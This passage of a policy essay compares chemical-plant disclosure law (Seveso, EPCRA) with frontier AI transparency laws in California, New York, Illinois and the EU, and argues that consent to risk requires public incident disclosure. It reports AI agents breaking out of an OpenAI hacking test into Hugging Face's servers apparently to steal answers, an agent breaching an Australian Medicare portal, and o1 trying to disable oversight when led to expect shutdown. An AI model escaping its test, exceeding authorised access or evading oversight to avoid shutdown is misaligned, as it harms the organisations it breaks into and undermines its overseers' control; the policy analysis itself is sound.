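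A neighbour can find out the quantity by requesting the inventory of dangerous substances. They can also request the safety report, which would be more revealing because it contains the operator's own analysis of what could go wrong. Under Article 22, anybody can ask the authority for any other information it holds under the directive, such as an inspection report. They could not get an internal document like Union Carbide's 1982 survey of Bhopal this way unless the company had given it to the authority. However, an operator who left such findings out of its safety report would have trouble defending the omission.

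The authority can refuse a request on grounds set out in a separate EU directive on environmental information, including public security and commercial confidentiality, but it must weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. The operator can also ask the authority to withhold parts of the safety report or inventory. If the authority withholds parts of the report, it must still release an amended version with at least general information about the hazards and their possible effects. A European operator may therefore be able to keep more information secret than an American one, which can withhold only a chemical's identity from its EPCRA forms on trade secret grounds. But EPCRA gives residents no equivalent of the safety report.

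Article 23 of the European Union directive lets a neighbour seek a review if the authority refuses or ignores a request for information. For projects that require consultation, members of the public concerned can challenge the decision before a court or another independent body. They can argue that the authority broke procedural rules or that the decision was unlawful.

American law is clearer about small leaks. The 50-pound leak in the US example exceeded a fixed quantity, so the operator had to report it immediately. The EU directive requires the operator to inform the authority as soon as practicable after a "major accident", which it defines as one that leads to serious danger, so somebody has to judge whether 50 pounds drifting over the fence qualifies. If the leak does qualify, the authority must tell the people likely to be affected, though the Joint Research Centre notes that the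 law sets no deadline. The directive has no counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory. The EU publishes data on routine emissions separately, through its industrial emissions portal.

### How well it works

The directive covers about 11,000 sites, 43% of them in the upper tier. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) describes how the 27 member states applied it between 2019 and 2022, based mainly on their governments' own reports.

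| Duty | Result for 2019–2022 | Previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information permanently available to the public | 96% of all sites | not given |
| Safety information actively provided to neighbours | 96% of upper-tier sites in 2022 | 91% |
| External emergency plan written, or authority decided none was needed | 96% of upper-tier sites | not given |
| External plan tested within three years | 79% of existing plans in 2022 | higher |
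| Inspection at least once a year | 65% of upper-tier sites | 69% |
| Inspection at least every three years | 86% of lower-tier sites | 65% |

Governments mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for the untested plans, and some also mentioned a lack of staff or money. Authorities did not necessarily neglect the upper-tier sites outside the 65% inspected yearly, because the directive lets them set another schedule. Nine countries used the power to prohibit operation at a total of 67 sites, 0.6% of all those covered.

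The accident figures are harder to use. The European Commission counted 87 events in its database, of which 62 were major accidents and 24 were near misses. Its text gives 40 deaths, only one of them off site, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24. It concludes that there were 22 major accidents a year, which is correct only if near misses are included. Some investigations were unfinished. The Commission presents the data as evidence that the directive keeps accidents rare, but without a comparison the figures cannot show how much of that rarity is due to the directive, let alone to its rules on public information. Serious accidents still happen. Magenta (2026) reports in *Seveso, 50 years on* that the Commission cited the 2019 Lubrizol fire in Rouen and the 2021 explosion in Leverkusen as reasons for vigilance.

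The two 96% figures for public information measure whether somebody published it, which is a low standard. *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024) summarises a series of Joint Research Centre workshops in 2022 for inspectors from 25 countries. Nearly all the countries said they did not actively check whether people had read or understood the information. The directive requires it to be "clear and intelligible", but no country described a specific way to check this. Technical experts usually write the information, and Struckl and Wood doubt that the public can follow it.

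In eight of the 25 countries the operator alone publishes the information, and in another six it shares the job with an authority. In about two-thirds of them, the operator's analysis also determines who counts as likely to be affected. An operator that misjudged where the gas would go, as Union Carbide's officials did at Institute, could therefore fail to send leaflets to the people in most danger.

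Even when the information is online, it can be hard to find. According to the Joint Research Centre paper, a reader may need to already know which website to check. Some countries have a central national site, while others leave publication to each operator. Struckl and Wood report that at least one country put nothing online, for security reasons. The Commission found that 22 member states used the internet to provide safety instructions and only five used leaflets. If neighbours get only a website, it is hard to see how they have received anything "without having to request it".

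Safety reports have a similar problem. Some fill many files, and a separate public version takes a lot of work to prepare. The Joint Research Centre warns that a badly edited version may reveal sensitive details or leave out so much that nobody can follow it. It also suggests that the people most interested in reading a safety report may be competitors or criminals on the other side of the world. That is a reasonable argument for restricting access to some technical details, but it does not justify giving the public an unreadable leaflet.

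Struckl and Wood add that most people take little interest in such risks until there is an emergency. They think the information is more useful when a town is considering a new development or somebody is buying a house. They also recommend giving neighbours of lower-tier sites the same information as neighbours of upper-tier sites, since a plant's legal category does not affect how dangerous a toxic cloud from it would be.

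### Consultation without a veto

The main difference from EPCRA is that the EU gives the public a say in decisions as well as information. EPCRA does not give Americans a hearing on whether a plant should be there, though local zoning law may. In the EU, the authority must invite comments before it approves a new Seveso site and explain afterwards how it took them into account. A neighbour who thinks the authority ignored the rules can challenge the approval.

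The authority can approve the MIC plant even if every household within range objects. It would have to publish its reasons, and a court could overturn the approval if the consultation was defective or the decision was unlawful, but not solely because the neighbours refused.

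## What frontier AI developers must disclose

European authorities must invite comments before they approve a plant that stores 40 tonnes of MIC, but a company can train and release a frontier AI model without public consultation. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to publish some information about their models' risks and to report the worst incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modelled on California's, and the EU has its own rules.

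### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a frontier model. Most of its duties are for "large" developers, which together with their affiliated companies have annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning towards the frontier model threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer that builds on an existing model must add together the operations from both stages of training.

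The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The 1985 leak at Institute sent more than a hundred people to hospital, but an AI accident that did the same would count as catastrophic only if more than 50 of them were seriously hurt.

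Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It covers ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities could be dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. But the law sets no minimum standard of safety, so a developer could choose very high danger thresholds and still comply, as long as it published and kept to them.

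Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. A smaller developer's report only has to include a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which shows how dangerous the model is. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that developers often publish with a new model.

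A developer may remove what it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require it to show that version to the state.

Other reports go only to officials. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises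 four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this kills or injures a person.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model kills or injures a person.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

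The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention cities or counties. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report containing only anonymised, aggregated information, which might include the number of incidents but not which companies' models were involved.

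Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they cannot read anyone else's reports. The developer may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks for taking serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but this part of the law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper.

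The law lets developers leave a great deal unreported. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody would probably fall outside the first three kinds of incident. Developers can keep full risk assessments and raw test results internal. The law also disregards risks from information people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. It does not cover training data, although a separate California law requires developers to post documentation about it.

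SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would face no fine under the law.

### What legislators removed

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts to propose a policy. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations, but legislators weakened it in response to opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes. These are the ones that matter most for disclosure:

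| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Large developer | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
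| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| New local rules on catastrophic risk | Allowed | Barred |

An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two more duties that are missing from the final law. Developers would have had to disclose when a model exceeded one of their danger thresholds, and whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. The shutdown disclosure would have been easy to make and useful, like a disclosure of whether the flare at the Bhopal plant was working.

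The loss of public assessments for internal models may be the most important change. A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it, and SB 53 requires no transparency report until release.

### SB 53 and EPCRA compared

| | EPCRA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Holding, using or releasing more than a set amount of a chemical | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, releasing it, or a critical safety incident |
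| Content | Chemical names, amounts, storage, health effects and releases | Risk framework, summaries of risk assessments, short incident reports |
| Deadline | Immediately for leaks; within 60 days for planning; yearly for inventories and the TRI | At release for transparency reports; 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; usually quarterly for internal use |
| Recipient | Local committee, state commission, fire department, EPA | The public, through the developer's website; Cal OES |
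| Public access | Emergency plans, data sheets, inventories, TRI data and written leak notices | Frameworks and transparency reports, but no individual incident reports or internal-use summaries |
| Trade secrets | Only a chemical's specific identity, after a justified claim that anyone can challenge | Any necessary redaction, with no procedure for challenging it |
| Penalties | About $70,000 for most failures, often per day; prison for knowingly failing to report a leak | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
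| Who may sue | Government, and any person over certain missing filings | Attorney general only |
| Local law | States and towns may require more | No new local rules on catastrophic risk |

SB 53 goes further than EPCRA in one respect, because it requires a large AI developer to publish its methods for preventing accidents and then follow them. No EPCRA form requires a plant to explain such methods. The framework is therefore closer to a Seveso safety report, but SB 53 does not let Cal OES block a model the way a European authority can block a plant.

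The two laws differ most in what they require after something goes wrong. A plant must report a release of 50 pounds of MIC beyond its site even if nobody is hurt, and neighbours can read the written notice. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report an incident only if it injures someone, and the report is secret.

SB 53's penalties are also weaker than they look. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which an EPCRA fine of $70,000 a day would pass on the fifteenth day. A developer with just enough revenue to count as large would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation of SB 53, and the biggest companies would lose a far smaller share.

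*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as an approach in which government trusts companies to design their own safeguards but verifies what they say about them. However, Cal OES receives summaries written by the developer, and the Act gives it no express power to inspect the company or demand the underlying assessment. The report recommends that California make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

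### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds that all three state laws follow the same template. They share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue cutoff, and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A developer that has prepared the California documents could therefore reuse most of them for the other two states.

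New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same published framework and transparency reports, but the framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail". Large developers must also tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services who owns them, and the office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

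Incident reports are due much sooner in New York than in California. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours from the time it determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. These reports are exempt from the public records law. Assessments of internal use are also exempt, although that exemption cites the wrong section of the Act, apparently by mistake. The first yearly summary of anonymised incidents is due in 2028. As in California, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage will usually go unreported.

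Unlike Cal OES, New York's new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so the state could give the public more information without passing another law. Only the attorney general can sue over missing documents or reports, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits, a requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that no other US state or federal law has required these audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026. Large developers must register from January 2027, but the framework and the audits are not required until January 2028.

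Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

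The audit should make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it. However, it tests compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with weak rules could pass. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report. If they obtain a full copy, that copy and the auditor's notes are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

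Illinois also keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and the first anonymised yearly report is due by January 2029. The penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them. Towns may not regulate frontier models at all, which is a wider ban than California's.

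### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The duties on new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

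Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. They must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains in more detail how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and, before releasing a model with systemic risk, a report on its risks and safeguards. They have to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore see much more than Cal OES does, even though the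 public sees no more than in California.

The code's incident rules are stricter than SB 53's. A signatory has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. The code has no $1 billion threshold, though signatories need not report minor incidents. Officials must protect confidential information in the reports.

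The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that would be $300 million, or 300 times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

Neighbours of a Seveso plant can ask for its safety report, but the AI Act gives people no similar right to read a developer's report to the AI Office. They could request it under the EU's general law on access to documents, but that law has an exception for commercial interests.

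### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of AI agents. The agents broke out of the test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

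At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This looks right for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody was reported hurt and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion. It is less clear for the fourth kind, deception of the developer. The law exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so Forkast, a news site, overstates the exemption when it describes containment failures during tests as outside the law. If the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report it.

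The intrusion might have counted under the earlier draft of SB 53, in which some categories did not require actual harm. Pho (2026) reported for Mission Local, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Wiener argues Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

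The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators rather than through the reporting law. According to Forkast, OpenAI took ten days to disclose the incident. That is within SB 53's 15-day limit, so even a duty to report would not necessarily have produced an earlier warning. New York's 72-hour limit might have, though the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI had reason to believe that its agents were responsible.

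If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code of practice might have required OpenAI to report it to the AI Office within five days of discovering the connection. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a developer could argue that the exemption covers an internal test that goes wrong.

In a second case, the victim did not notice the breach. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, so the breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law.

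Even if it had been, SB 53 would have required a report to officials in California but not to Australia, unless somebody was in imminent danger. An American chemical plant must notify the authorities in every area a leak is likely to affect. None of the three state AI laws requires a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into. A hospital in the same position might go on using compromised records for three months without knowing anything was wrong.

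### How much developers publish

SB 53 has given outside groups a standard to check developers against. The Midas Project, a watchdog, compares what developers have promised with what they have released. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, it also complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

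The second complaint shows why it matters that SB 53 makes frameworks public and binding. Without a published commitment, the Midas Project would have had little to compare the releases with. But while an environmental group could sue a chemical plant that had not filed its yearly inventory, the Midas Project can only try to persuade the attorney general to act against OpenAI.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to the effects of use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their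 models after release. The frontier developers in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, scored in the middle.

The average score fell partly because the index added harder questions and companies it had not scored before. The scores come from the month before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has worked. They do show that openness varied enormously when it was voluntary. SB 53 may not change the average much, because it requires nothing on several of the subjects where companies scored worst.

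### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt all three state laws by replacing them with a single national one. SB 53 already states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets Cal OES allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's.

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In June 2026, Trump signed another order, which Latham & Watkins describes as creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the bill did too little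 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It takes its provisions on frontier developers from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards, meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, for transparency, incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits. The audits would go beyond what California requires now.

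OpenAI prefers to build a national standard from state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It has endorsed the three laws' shared template as a basis for that standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Adopting the template nationally would spare developers conflicting rules, but it would also extend SB 53's secrecy about incidents to the rest of the country.

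The state laws still stood in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported EPIC's argument that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase them. Congress can override them, and the effect on the public would depend on whether it set a minimum or a maximum for disclosure. EPCRA sets only a minimum, which states may exceed. A federal AI law that overrode the states would stop New York from using its new power to make developers publish more.

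## The case that consent requires public disclosure

California, New York and Illinois all keep reports of individual AI incidents from the public. On one view, people cannot consent to the risks of frontier AI while developers and officials keep such facts to themselves. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without consent, which can come from those people or from institutions that act for them.
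2. Consent to a risk is void if somebody has hidden important facts about it.
3. An institution can consent for people only if they can find out what it agreed to and hold it responsible.
4. Frontier AI imposes a serious risk on the public.
5. Developers hold many of the important facts about that risk and can gain by withholding them.
6. Therefore the law must make developers disclose those facts, and disclose them to the public.

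No single writer defends all of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Newsom's expert group, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discuss AI directly and call for more transparency, but they argue mainly from accountability and liability rather than consent. The writers on consent had other dangers in mind, such as radiation and chemical plants, and applying their arguments to AI is an extension.

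The conclusion is also limited, since disclosure alone gives nobody the power to refuse.

Many people would reject the fourth premise, but those who do so because the safety tests look reassuring are relying on the developers' own evidence.

### Consent and hidden facts

The philosopher Douglas MacLean writes that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from an assault with a deadly weapon, and that activities putting others at risk of harm or death require it. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them first. The first premise is more plausible because it covers only serious risks and lets institutions consent on people's behalf.

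The second premise is easier to accept. If a surgeon hides the main danger of an operation, a patient who agrees to the operation has not agreed to that danger. Shrader-Frechette (2007), in *Trimming Exposure Data, Putting Radiation Workers at Risk*, applies the idea to a workforce. US rules let radiation workers receive much higher doses than the public, and most scientists think the harm accumulates, with no safe threshold. Workers therefore need to know their total dose to give informed consent. Shrader-Frechette proposes a national registry that would begin by recording each worker's total dose.

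Suppose a welder has worked at four nuclear plants, and each accurately told her the dose she received there. She still might not know her total dose if nobody has added the four together. AI incidents could raise the same problem. If five developers each saw one model evade its monitoring, each might treat it as a fluke, but someone who read all five reports would see a pattern.

### New technology as a social experiment

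In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental by this definition, but a new bridge of a known design is not. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society, because some of its effects will appear only once people are using it, when it may be hard to remove. His examples include swarm robots and automated vehicles but not frontier models. Still, a new frontier model fits the definition fairly well, because nobody has lived with its abilities before.

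Experiments on people normally require their informed consent. In an engineering ethics textbook first published in 1983, Martin and Schinzinger extended this rule to technology. Where nobody can identify every person affected, they would let a group of people with similar interests and exposure consent on everyone's behalf, as long as the information a rational person would need is widely available in an understandable form.

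Van de Poel thinks informed consent does not work for groups. If the group must be unanimous, one member can block a technology however much good it would do. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the result is still informed consent. The problem is worse for collective risks, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, than for a sunscreen that people can choose not to buy. And with a truly new technology, the information that a rational person would need may not exist.

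Van de Poel replaces informed consent with four conditions from a list of sixteen. The people affected must be informed, a democratically legitimised body must approve the experiment, and those affected must be able to influence how it runs and to withdraw from it. He therefore supports only part of the argument, because he keeps the duty to inform but gives up individual consent, and his other conditions require more than disclosure. Frontier AI falls well short of them, since no public body in California has to approve a model before its release.

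His framework may also start too late for AI, because it concerns the introduction of a technology into society. Kierans and colleagues point out that some risks arise during development, when a model might escape control or someone might steal it. If so, the experiment begins before anyone outside the company can use the model.

Van de Poel's point about missing information is a serious problem for the second premise. The obvious reply is that consent is void if somebody hides a fact, but not if nobody knows it. A developer can publish its test results and admit what it has not tested. But a rule that only prohibited hiding facts would reward companies for not investigating risks.

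In *Chemical industry accidents, liability, and community right to know*, written a few months before EPCRA became law, Baram (1986) argued that a company's duty to warn brings two more duties. The company must make reasonable efforts to identify hazards, or its warnings will mean little. It must also act to control the hazards it finds, as well as warn people about them. For an AI developer, this would mean testing for dangerous abilities before release and acting on alarming results as well as publishing them.

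### What companies knew about tobacco and climate change

Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. They describe two older industries to show what can happen when companies keep such information private.

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. From 1966, US law required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that wording instead of a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. A 1998 legal settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

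A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and possibly melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer warned its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

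These cases show that companies can mislead the public for decades about a risk they profit from. They are weaker evidence that secrecy was the main problem, because outside researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the energy companies' findings matched those of academics. The companies succeeded largely by casting doubt on facts that were already public. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly call transparency "necessary but insufficient" and want independent experts to check what companies say.

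The claim that companies hold the important facts is more convincing for frontier AI than it was for cigarettes. An epidemiologist could count deaths among smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but nobody outside an AI developer can test a model that the developer has neither released nor agreed to share.

The claim about motives is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to equate AI developers' motives with those of tobacco and oil companies. Many developers have called for transparency, and some have published embarrassing results of a kind that a tobacco company probably would not have published in 1954. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of test runs when it was led to believe that it would be shut down.

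Still, the argument does not depend on developers being dishonest. If disclosure is voluntary, a reader cannot tell whether a company that reports no problems has none. A company that honestly reports its problems may suffer for it, because it looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing. Kierans and colleagues think competition already pushes developers to put capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. A legal duty on all developers to disclose would at least remove the disadvantage of publishing first.

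### Capabilities, incidents and safeguards

Few people could use everything a developer knows, and some of it would help attackers. The case for public disclosure needs only the facts that bear on people's decisions, and these are of three kinds:

| Facts disclosed | A voter could decide | A user could decide | A local official could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: the dangerous things a model can do | Whether to support limits on releasing such models | How much access to give the model, for example to email or a bank account | Whether the town's water and hospital computers need better protection |
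| Incidents: what has gone wrong, and how often | Whether the present law is working | Whether to stop using the model or switch to another | Whether to check the town's systems for the same kind of intrusion |
| Hazards and safeguards: what the developer thinks could go wrong, and what it does to prevent it | Whether companies' own rules are strict enough | Which company to trust with private or important work | Whether to buy the model, and what to put in the emergency plan |

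In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said that the model had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. A hospital's head of computing could have used this disclosure about capabilities to argue for fixing old software sooner. An incident report would have been more immediately useful to the Australian officials who learned late of the Medicare breach.

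People could easily misread one kind of fact if they saw it without the others. A developer that reports no incidents might have a safe model or poor monitoring. For the same reason, Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how much time outside testers had with the model, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to say what they found.

They also cite the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 47% for disclosing risks but only 31% for disclosing the measures they take to reduce them.

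All the decisions in the table can be made without dangerous technical detail. A voter needs to know that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, but does not need the instructions. Bommasani and colleagues would publish general information about risks but report a specific flaw first to the people who can fix it.

They prefer publication to private reports for practical reasons. Citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources. But they accept that disclosure to a government agency or an approved auditor may sometimes be enough. They therefore support publication as the usual rule, which is a weaker position than the conclusion of the consent argument.

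The US Constitution may limit what a state can make a company publish, because forced disclosure can infringe the company's freedom of speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A count of intrusions should meet that test more easily than a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, although voters might learn more from the estimate.

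### Have people consented by using AI?

One objection is that people have already consented. Those who use AI products have usually accepted the company's terms of service, and they could have stayed away.

Accepting terms of service is poor evidence of informed consent, even to the user's own risks, because few people read the terms. Facebook once changed some users' news feeds to study the effect on their emotions. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes the debate that followed, including whether agreeing to Facebook's terms counted as informed consent to take part in an experiment.

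A better reply is that most of the serious risks fall on people other than the customers. Farmers who bought Union Carbide's pesticide were not accepting the risk of a gas leak on behalf of the families in Jai Prakash Nagar. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once its use is widespread. They add that a model may run inside another product without the user knowing. Some risks involve no customers. According to Kierans and colleagues, companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before anyone else can.

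Even people who seem to choose a risk may have little choice. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) describes a "consent dilemma" in which the people best able to give informed consent to dangerous jobs are the least likely to take them. Her example is coal mining in Appalachia, where absentee corporations controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights, as well as the only jobs. A miner could take a dangerous job, have no job, or leave home. An office worker whose employer insists on an AI tool faces a milder version of the same choice.

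These replies defeat the objection for risks to third parties, but they do not show that users never consent to anything. Someone who reads a clear warning that a chatbot invents sources, and uses it anyway when other tools are available, has accepted that risk.

### Have people consented by electing governments?

Elections are a more promising basis for consent because, under the argument, institutions can act for people. Van de Poel treats approval by a democratically legitimised body as a form of collective consent. Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, and those legislators chose to keep incident reports secret. On that view, Californians may have consented to both the risk and the secrecy.

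Legislatures permit most activities by leaving them alone, so one that debated catastrophic AI risk and decided against stricter rules has arguably accepted some of that risk. It is therefore not very convincing to reply that SB 53 set up a reporting system and did not approve any particular model.

A stronger argument is that voters cannot judge a government's performance without facts about it. Residents of Bhopal could hardly have voted against their local government for tolerating safety problems if they did not know about them. Likewise, the anonymised yearly totals that Californians will get could not show them whether officials had ignored a serious warning about a particular company.

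But this does not prove that every report must be public. Voters accept secrecy about military plans and police investigations, as long as they know roughly what the government is doing and trust somebody independent to check it. They might be able to hold officials to account for AI if the government published a summary of each serious incident, naming the developer, after the immediate danger had passed. The reply therefore justifies publishing much more than California does, but not everything developers report.

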